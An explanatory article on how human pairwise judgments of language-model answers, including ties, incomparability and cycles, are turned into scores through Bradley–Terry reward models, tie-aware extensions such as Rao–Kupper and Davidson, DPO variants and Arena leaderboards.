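# Ties, incomparability and cycles in human judgments of AI outputs

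## How comparisons of answers become a single score

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developers first train it on a huge body of text and then adjust it so that people find its answers more useful. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the developers ask people to compare answers. An annotator, who makes these comparisons for training or evaluation, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a pairwise comparison. The developers usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer one number, its score, to many thousands of these comparisons. They then tune the language model towards answers with high scores.

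Giving each answer to a prompt a single score ranks the answers from worst to best. Human judgments do not always fit such a ranking. People sometimes call two answers equally good, find that they cannot compare them, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Suppose someone asks a language model what to do for a friend whose dog has just died, and the model produces three answers. Answer A is a warm message of condolence, ready to send. Answer B lists practical ways to help: bring dinner, phone the vet, go for a walk together. Answer C is a paragraph of stock phrases about time healing all wounds.

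### From a comparison to a tuned model

Suppose an annotator compares three answers, A, B and C, in pairs. The annotator prefers A to C and B to C, but hesitates between A and B because one is kinder and the other more useful. The form only allows a choice of A or B, so the annotator picks A. The dataset now contains three labels, with no record that the choice between A and B was harder than the others.

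Developers often collect comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank several answers at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Annotators cannot record a cycle in a ranking, even if they would have produced one by comparing the same answers pair by pair.

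InstructGPT's training had three steps, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still present them as the standard process:

1. Annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The researchers fitted a reward model to rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The reward model was itself a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
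3. On 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty limited how far it could drift from the model of step 1.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used an earlier version of the same loop, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. In the reinforcement learning step, human judgments affect the language model only through the score, so this step cannot recover anything annotators thought about A and B that the score doesn't capture.

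People are asked to compare answers rather than mark them out of five partly because comparing is often easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. They found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Marks also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average mark on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When the experts compared pairs instead, each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for marks. This modest gain also favours comparisons, though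 aesthetic taste is not the same as judging a chatbot's answer.

Annotators record their preferences on different scales. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Before training, almost everyone reduces the comparisons to one chosen and one rejected answer, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's 2026 course. Meta's Llama 2 was a partial exception, because its developers trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when annotators had a stronger preference. They dropped this for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at scale, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*. Some developers also replace the annotator with a language model, called a judge model, and the mix of human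 and machine labels behind the latest systems is not public.

### Four judgments and the orders they form

An annotator comparing answers A and B may judge that A is better, that A is worse, that the two are equally good (indifference), or that none of these is true (incomparability). A tie is the label that results when the annotator picks neither answer, whatever the reason.

Philosophers and economists describe sets of such judgments by two properties, completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the usual definitions. Completeness means that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. An annotator with complete preferences over answers A, B and C has a verdict on every pair, even if a verdict is "equal". Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It also means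 that if A and B are equally good and B and C are equally good, then A and C are equally good.

A ranking with both properties is a total order, or a strict total order if it has no ties. Logicians often call the version with ties a total preorder or weak ordering. A partial order is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the annotator might put A and B above C but find A and B incomparable.

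| Judgments of the three answers | Complete? | Transitive? | Can one score per answer represent them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B, B above C, A above C | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example 2, 1, 0 |
| A equal to B, both above C | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example 1, 1, 0 |
| A and B incomparable, both above C | No | Yes | No: any two numbers are equal or one is larger |
| A above B, B above C, C above A | Yes | No | No: A's score would have to exceed itself |

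The last column uses a strict standard, under which A must have the higher score exactly when A is better, and equal scores must mean equally good. Only total orders can meet it. A partial order can still satisfy a weaker rule, under which the better answer always has the higher score but a higher score does not always mean a better answer. For example, if A is better than C but incomparable to B, the scores could be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and a reader could not tell from the scores alone that A was judged better than C but not better than B.

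### The Bradley–Terry model

So far a score has fixed only an order, and 2, 1, 0 would do as well as 100, 7, −3. Real annotators also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Developers therefore want scores that predict how often one answer wins, and for this they normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The chance that A beats B is

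$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that annotators pick whichever answer seems worth more to them. Each time an annotator looks at an answer, its apparent worth is its score plus a random disturbance. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

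If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between A and B is 1, so A should beat B 1/(1 + e⁻¹) of the time, or about 73%. B should beat C equally often. The gap between A and C is 2, so A should beat C about 88% of the time. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time.

To find the scores, the developers start from the labels and work backwards. For each comparison they compute a loss, a number that is small when the model gave the recorded choice a high probability:

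$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average loss. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A over B, the loss on those comparisons is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. This method is logistic regression on score differences.

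The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves these differences unchanged, so the predicted chances and the loss stay the same too. InstructGPT's researchers therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and chose it so that the answers their annotators had written scored 0 on average. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that a different constant can even be added for each prompt without changing any predicted preference, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model might score a condolence message 3 and some tax advice 1, but its data contain no comparisons that could confirm or contradict that gap.

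A high score also does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert points out that every answer to a prompt may be wrong, and the chosen one merely better than the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It recommends testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training, checking whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and examining how the tuned language model behaves.

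### Where each pattern meets the model

Incomparability violates completeness. The reward model must give A and B each a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they were unable to compare two clips, and then left those comparisons out of the data. With a two-button form, annotators can't give that answer, so their forced choice goes into the dataset as an ordinary preference.

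Cycles break transitivity, but the Bradley–Terry model allows for occasional cycles in the labels because it treats choices as partly random. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the choices are independent, one round of the three comparisons produces a cycle about 13% of the time. The model cannot represent a cycle in the underlying probabilities, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A single cycle in the labels is therefore weak evidence against the model, but it becomes strong evidence if it persists over many repetitions.

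The model also requires more than transitivity. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between their scores add up. If annotators chose A over C only 75% of the time, their majority choices would still be transitive, but no set of scores would fit all three percentages.

Ties are a milder problem, because a total order can give A and B the same score. But the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, which leaves none for a third outcome. Equal scores therefore predict that annotators will split evenly between A and B, not that any will decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues handled ties by recording "equally good" as half a win for each answer. The loss on such a label is lowest when the two scores are equal. Other models add a tie as a separate outcome.

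*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model, which it says are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, one number determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. It does not list completeness, perhaps because a choice between two outcomes already assumes it. InstructGPT's researchers found that pairs from the same ranking were not independent. The pairs were so closely related that shuffling them all together made the reward model overfit after one pass through the data, so the researchers had to process each ranking's pairs as a group.

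Lambert's objection is broader. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the judgments that train language models, because those judgments shift over time, depend on how the question is put, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex. Lambert bases this argument more on work in other fields than on measurements of annotators, and also calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation. How much harm the approximation does depends on how common the exceptions are.

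### Scores without a reward model, and scores for whole models

Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra. The reinforcement learning step has a known ideal solution, in which the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Turning this round expresses the score through the two probabilities:

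$$r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\text{tuned probability of } A}{\text{original probability of } A} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the difference r(A) − r(B). The remaining terms go directly into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model most strongly puts in the wrong order. This method is much simpler than training a separate reward model, but it still assumes a single order. Each answer still has a score, which depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and these scores can't represent a stable cycle any better than a reward model's scores can.

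Public leaderboards apply the same formula to whole language models. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into rankings. Its open-source code for the calculation is *Arena-Rank*. Each language model gets a score based on votes from many people about many prompts.

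Besides choosing one answer, voters can call the two a tie or, in LMArena's description, find that neither is up to their standards. The published ranking has a different kind of tie. Arena gives every model a unique rank and a rank spread, which is the best and worst positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap. More votes can separate models tied in this sense, but votes on other answers don't change a voter's tie, which is a judgment about two particular answers.

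## What a tie means and how a model can learn from it

Ties are common when people can record them. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that 29.4% of the votes in one public set from Chatbot Arena were ties. A developer training on such votes has to decide what to infer from a tie, and the right inference depends on why the voter picked neither answer.

### Reasons for picking neither answer

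An annotator who reads two answers about the friend's dog might decline to choose for any of these reasons:

- The answers are equally good. Two condolence messages might differ only in the order of their sentences.
- One answer is slightly better, but the annotator doesn't notice the difference.
- Both answers are bad, and the annotator doesn't want to reward either.
- The annotator doesn't know enough. If the answers give different doses of a sedative for the friend's other dog, most people can't tell which dose is safe.
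- The annotator isn't interested and clicks "tie" to reach the next pair.

The annotator may also find the answers incomparable, which the next section covers.

If the answers are equally good, they should get equal scores, and if the annotator missed a small difference, their scores should be close. If the annotator chose a tie because both answers are bad, one may still be worse than the other. Both should score low, but a reward model can't learn this from a tie, because it learns only from differences between scores. A tie from ignorance or boredom is no evidence about the scores. If two answers give different doses of a sedative and the annotator ties them because they don't know which is right, the scores could be as far apart as those of any two answers in the dataset.

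Arena gives voters a separate option for two bad answers, but most datasets use one label for all ties. The reason for a tie is often unclear from the label alone. Guo and colleagues reproduce a vote on two answers to a question about the height of Mount Everest. One model gave the height in a single sentence. The other gave the same height and added a paragraph about the mountain's location, name and popularity with climbers. The voter saw no obvious difference. Perhaps the voter cared only about the height, or perhaps they valued the extra paragraph about as much as the other answer's brevity.

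### Small differences that add up

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce showed why people's preferences may not fit a ranking when some differences are too small to notice. Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing by a hundredth of a cube per cup, from one cube in the first to five in the last. Suppose someone prefers the first cup to the last but can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, this person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

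Luce called the resulting pattern a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a worth u, and there is a fixed threshold t:

$$A \text{ is better than } B \text{ exactly when } u(A) - u(B) > t$$

When the difference is no larger than t in either direction, the person is indifferent. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0 and the threshold is 1.5. The annotator then ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. "Better than" is still transitive, because two differences above the threshold add up to an even larger one. Only indifference fails to carry over. (If a person applies thresholds to several criteria in turn, a pattern called a lexicographic semiorder, even "better than" can run in a circle.)

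The same thing can happen with text. An annotator who likes short condolence messages may not mind one extra word. Given two hundred versions of a message, each one word longer than the one before, the annotator might call every consecutive pair a tie but clearly prefer the first version to the last.

A single score per answer can represent a semiorder only with a threshold, which the Bradley–Terry model lacks. Suppose a developer fits the model to the three labels above and records each tie as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did. In the best fit, A scores about 0.76 above B, and B scores the same amount above C. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, although the annotator saw no difference between them, and that A beats C 82% of the time. The scores still put the answers in the right order, which the two ties alone could not have done.

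### When voters call a draw

Voting sites such as Arena have collected more ties from people than any other source. The usual rating methods treat a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong. In Elo, the system best known from chess, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to average 0.64, so a tie lowers its rating and raises its opponent's.

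*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these adjustments improve the ratings. The researchers used 106,000 votes on text answers by 55 models, 24,000 on answers by 13 models with web search, and 30,000 on answers by 17 models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings before each vote and updating the ratings after it. They then repeated the procedure without updating the ratings after draws, but still included draws among the outcomes to predict.

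Skipping rating updates for draws improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a Bradley–Terry model that updates after each vote, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The accuracies themselves were low. On the search dataset, for example, the Bradley–Terry model went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from having fewer updates.

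The researchers suspected that draws depend more on the query than on the models. They asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 of the text votes from 0 to 5. Queries with the lowest difficulty rating were 37% more likely to end in a draw (a risk ratio of 1.37), and those with the lowest subjectivity rating were 35% more likely. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. The gap between the two models' ratings also mattered little across all 106,000 votes. The chance of a draw stayed close to average for most gaps and fell only slightly in the widest tenth, to risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96.

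Tang and colleagues explain this by saying that almost any model can answer a very easy query, and that a highly objective query tends to have one right answer, which both models give. This is plausible, but GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, so the finding depends on how closely its labels for easy queries match the voters' judgments. The skipped updates are evidence against only one way of using draws, pulling the two models' ratings together. Draws could still be informative about the two answers. TrueSkill, which already allows for draws in its model of each match, gained the least from ignoring them.

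Arena votes rarely show whether a second person would also have called a tie, but one small study does. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers, written by six language models for 20 prompts. They excluded one person who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves. The remaining five agreed at 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, the disagreement was between a tie and a decisive choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure.

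These annotators called a tie 23% of the time. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate and split the rest evenly between the two answers, about 54% of their disagreements would have been between a tie and a choice. The observed 63% is somewhat higher, but much of it is what any group would produce with three labels and this many ties. The high agreement on decisive choices is more informative. Annotators who saw a difference mostly agreed on its direction, and they disagreed more about whether there was a difference worth recording. Either different thresholds or different amounts of patience among annotators would produce this pattern.

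The number of ties also depends on the instructions and on the judge. In the same study, six judge models scored answers from 1 to 10 and gave both answers in a pair the same score between 22% and 42% of the time. When the instructions instead asked for a choice and did not mention ties, the same judges returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) put the same question to two language models, asking whether the paired answers in a dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons were equally good. Llama 3 70B found 847 ties and Qwen2 72B found 3,553.

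### Two formulas with room for a tie

Language-model research that gives ties their own probability mostly uses one of two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the older one in 1967. They assumed that a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. This is Luce's threshold with noise added. With θ = e^α, the probabilities are

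$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \theta e^{r(B)}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, e^{r(A)} e^{r(B)}}{(e^{r(A)} + \theta e^{r(B)})(e^{r(B)} + \theta e^{r(A)})}$$

If θ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties have no probability, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Roger Davidson's formula of 1970 starts from a different requirement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equals e^(r(A) − r(B)). Davidson wanted to keep this ratio after adding ties, and also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The result is

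$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + 2\nu e^{(r(A)+r(B))/2}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r(A)+r(B))/2}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + 2\nu e^{(r(A)+r(B))/2}}$$

Here ν sets how common ties are, and with ν = 0 the formula is again the Bradley–Terry model.

Chen and colleagues chose θ = 3 and ν = 1, which make two equally good answers tie half the time. With these values, the formulas give the following percentages:

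| Gap, r(A) − r(B) | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 48 | 42 | 39 | 47 |
| 2 | 71 | 25 | 53 | 39 |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 78 | 21 |

Ties become rarer much faster under Rao–Kupper as the gap grows. The formulas also give different results for decisive votes, the ones that aren't ties. With a gap of 1, A wins 73% of decisive votes under Davidson, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but 81% under Rao–Kupper. The Rao–Kupper figure is higher because its threshold turns close calls into ties, which removes most of the weaker answer's wins.

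Both formulas make a tie most likely when the scores are equal, which can be consistent with the arena votes, where the gap between ratings hardly mattered. A rating is a model's average over many prompts, while r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt. Suppose luck shifts the gap between two models' answers by 3 on every prompt, in favour of either model equally often. If the models are equally strong on average, the gap is always 3, and Davidson's formula with ν = 1 gives a 30% chance of a tie. If one model is stronger by 1 on average, the gap is 4 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. The chances of a tie are then 21% and 39%, which average 30% again. In this example, the chance of a tie on each prompt depends only on how close the two answers' scores are, yet the vote counts would show no link between ties and the models' ratings.

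The arena result is therefore compatible with both formulas. Even the extra draws on easy and objective queries fit them, since two models of different strength are likely to answer such queries equally well. But Tang and colleagues measured only the gap between models, and testing the formulas would require measuring the gap between answers, for instance by collecting many votes on the same pair. Casu and colleagues found some evidence that closeness matters. Their judge models had no tie option, and when a question was repeated, they were least consistent on pairs of similar quality.

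Each formula has one parameter for all prompts, so it gives any two pairs with the same gap the same chance of a tie, and better data would not fix this. For example, nearly everyone might call two correct statements of Everest's height equal, while half the annotators might firmly prefer a warm condolence message and the other half a list of practical help. Wins are evenly balanced in both cases, so the best-fitting gap is zero and the formulas predict the same share of ties.

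*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) offers part of a solution. It describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale, instead of one number. If two answers are both certain to get a 7, they always tie. If each is equally likely to get a 3 or a 7, they tie only half the time, although their average ratings are equal. However, the model is meant to express uncertainty and absolute quality, and it is trained only on chosen and rejected answers. Its loss rewards a higher rating for the chosen answer and gives no credit for equal ratings.

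### What a forced choice does to the scores

Developers often discard ties. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3's annotators could call an answer significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the developers kept only comparisons with the first two labels. Other datasets have no tie option, so annotators have to pick a side even if they see no difference.

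Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out how such forced choices affect a reward model. They assumed that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper formula and choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. Half of the ties then become wins for each answer. If the true gap is 1 and θ is 3, A wins 47.5% of comparisons outright and gets half of the 41.5% that would have been ties, for a total of 68.3%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices learns a gap of 0.77. In general, with a true gap of Δ,

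$$\text{learned gap} = \Delta + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is smaller than the gap between the Rao–Kupper scores, but the order of the answers doesn't change. Recording each tie as half a win for each answer has the same effect on average as picking a winner at random, so it shrinks the gap by the same amount. The smaller gap correctly predicts how often annotators pick A when they have to choose.

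The researchers then corrected for the shrinkage during direct preference optimization (DPO). They used human forced choices from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with no recorded ties. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decisive comparisons judged by Llama and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen.

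A second experiment used the ties that Llama and Qwen had found in the same dataset. One copy of Pythia-2.8B was trained with the Rao–Kupper formula and another with ordinary DPO, which had to treat one answer in each tied pair as better. The Rao–Kupper copy won more often as the share of tied pairs rose, and did best when all the pairs were ties. But in that all-ties case, it should have barely changed during training. In DPO an answer's score depends on how far its probability has moved from the original model, so every score gap starts at zero, which is already the ideal gap for a tied pair. Meanwhile, the other copy was learning from arbitrary labels. The all-ties result is therefore better evidence that forced labels do harm than that the model learned anything from the ties.

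### Putting a tie into the loss

The simplest way to train on ties is to turn each label into a number between 0 and 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues use 1 if the first answer is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie, with values in between for labels such as "slightly better". Writing z for this number and Δ for the gap between the two scores, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -z \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - (1-z) \log \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

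With z = 0.5, this is the half-win rule again. The researchers justify it by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels reduce a standard bound on how badly a model can overfit, because each label contains less random noise.

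They tested this on about 77,000 comparisons that originally had only two labels. A large reward model scored the answers, and the researchers drew new labels from its scores, so none of the ties came from human judgment. They then trained two small reward models on different versions of the labels and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. The model based on Llama 3.2 1B got 76.7% right with two labels, 80.2% with a third label for ties and 81.0% with five labels. The one based on Gemma 2 2B went from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties and did no better with five labels. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the choice of labels made almost no difference.

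A further experiment fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Raising the share from zero to 25% increased accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma, but only from 76.6% to 76.7% for Llama. With 50% ties, both models were less accurate than with none. When every comparison was a tie, accuracy fell to 50% or below for both, since a reward model can fit such data by giving all answers the same score.

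Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that this approach makes the Rao–Kupper formula unnecessary, because a reward model only has to guide later training towards better answers and does not have to predict how often people call a tie. The formula also adds a parameter to tune, and would need more parameters for five labels. The argument is reasonable if the developer only wants a score. But with this loss, a hundred ties have the same effect as fifty votes for each answer, so a developer who wants to know whether people are indifferent or divided has to keep the original labels.

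### Direct preference optimization with ties

Chen and colleagues put both tie formulas into DPO. For a clear preference, training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and for a tie it moves the gap towards zero. They tested this on translation and summarization, and constructed the ties for both tasks.

In the translation task, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair. In the summarization task, the researchers started from human comparisons of Reddit summaries, in which people had always picked a winner. They first trained a model with ordinary DPO. Then, for each post, they relabelled the pair with the smallest gap between the model's scores as a tie. Some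 of these may be pairs where people had a clear preference that the model failed to learn.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse in almost every setting, which supports the common practice of dropping them. With either tie formula, adding ties no longer hurt the results. The best translations and summaries were then about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the tuned model had drifted less from the original.

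Training on ties also helped the models recognise them. On new Chinese–English translations, the researchers used the Rao–Kupper formula to label each pair as clear or tied. With ordinary DPO, trained only on clear pairs, this method correctly labelled 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the tied ones. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper formula changed these figures to 75% and 72%. When two translations were nearly identical, ordinary DPO had usually given one of them almost all of the probability of winning. A tie in this test means that two translations have close BLEURT scores, and a human reader might or might not judge them to be tied.

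Guo and colleagues developed a similar method, TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), which is also based on the Rao–Kupper formula. They first tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and counted two answers as tied if their scores were equal, which was true of 17% of pairs. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties, then had GPT-4 Turbo grade the models' replies to MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, on a scale up to 10.

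TODO usually beat ordinary DPO, even without any ties, so part of its advantage doesn't come from learning from them. When all the pairs were clear, Mistral scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO. The only difference between the methods in that case is TODO's threshold, which requires a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. As ties replaced clear pairs, Mistral's score with TODO fell steadily to 6.24. Llama did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 compared with 6.74 with none.

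Their other dataset contained real votes from Chatbot Arena, 17% of them ties. This is the only one of these training experiments that used ties supplied by people. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs and tested it on 1,500. Including ties raised TODO's accuracy on the test comparisons from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered ordinary DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%, as the theory predicts. But these differences are small for a test of this size, in which each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. The effect on TODO also depended on the threshold α. Including ties raised its accuracy by 1.7 points with α at 0.1 and by 0.3 points at 0.5, but lowered it by 0.9 points at 0.8.

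Researchers have not agreed on a value for this threshold. In their main UltraFeedback experiments, Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes equally good answers tie 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues assumed 50%, and Liu, Ge and Zhu's preferred value implies 67%. All three groups chose their values by assumption or by how well training went, and none estimated the threshold from how often annotators rate answers of known quality as tied.

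### Leaving tied answers uncompared

So far, each method that trains on ties has used them to pull two scores together. Graph Direct Preference Optimization, or GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced, makes no comparison between tied answers. It takes several answers to the same prompt and sorts them into groups from best to worst. Each answer then competes only with the answers in lower groups. If A and B are tied above C and D, the loss for A is

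$$\text{loss}(A) = -\log \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(C)} + e^{s(D)}}$$

where s is the score that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities. B has the same loss with its own score in place of A's. No term compares A with B, so a tie does not directly push their scores in either direction. Both still learn from C and D, which makes this different from throwing tied answers away.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on eight of its own answers to each prompt. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH-500) and programming exercises (APPS). Automatic checks determined which answers were tied. Two mathematics answers were tied if both were right or both were wrong, and two programs were tied if they passed the same share of tests. Ordinary DPO used one of the best and one of the worst of the eight answers,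 while a method called PRO ranked all eight in a strict order, so tied answers were ordered arbitrarily.

GraphDPO got 92.4% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 88.8% for PRO and 87.1% for DPO. On MATH-500 the figures were 87.4%, 82.3% and 82.7%, and on APPS they were 72.9%, 68.8% and 68.4%. On each task, it also beat the strongest of the other methods tested by 1 to 4 points. Adding a verified solution to each group of answers raised its results a little further. These gains are larger than those in most of the other experiments with ties. But GraphDPO also changes how the loss combines the eight answers, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from leaving tied answers uncompared.

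It is also unclear whether the method would work as well with human ties. In GSM8K, two correct solutions are tied even if one is much easier to follow, and the check gives the same result every time. Human ties are less consistent, and they may not form groups, because grouping requires ties to be transitive. If an annotator ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, like Luce's coffee drinker, putting B in any group contradicts at least one of those judgments. The GraphDPO loss would still work if it compared only A with C and left B out, but Liu, Sun and colleagues tested only answers that can be sorted into groups.

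## When neither answer is better and they are not equal

An annotator can think that neither of two answers is better without thinking that they are equally good. Suppose someone asks whether their dog would have lived if they had gone to the vet a day earlier. A frank answer is that it probably would have, with a list of the illness's early signs so that the owner can spot them in another dog. A gentle answer is that these signs are easy to miss and that the owner did what any caring person would have done. An annotator may admire each answer for a different reason and be unable to say which is better. Most forms record this as a tie or a forced choice, just as they would if the annotator thought the answers were equally good.

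### The small-improvement test

Philosophers tell the two cases apart by slightly improving one of the options. Call the frank answer F and the gentle answer G, and let F+ be the frank answer with one clumsy sentence rewritten. If F and G are equally good, F+ should be better than G, since it is better than F. But an annotator who hesitated between F and G may hesitate just as much between F+ and G, because better wording does not settle whether the owner needs honesty or comfort.

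The argument runs as follows:

1. F is not better than G, and G is not better than F.
2. F+ is better than F.
3. F+ is not better than G.
4. If F and G were equally good, anything better than F would also be better than G.
5. So F and G are not equally good.

The conclusion follows, because premises 2 and 4 would otherwise make F+ better than G, which premise 3 denies.

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, since the annotator can read F+ and F side by side. The change has to be small and must not affect the answer's frankness. If the new sentence also softened the tone, F+ would be partly a gentle answer. If it corrected a serious medical error, F+ might be better than G even though F and G were incomparable. So an annotator's preference for F+ over G does not show that F and G were equal.

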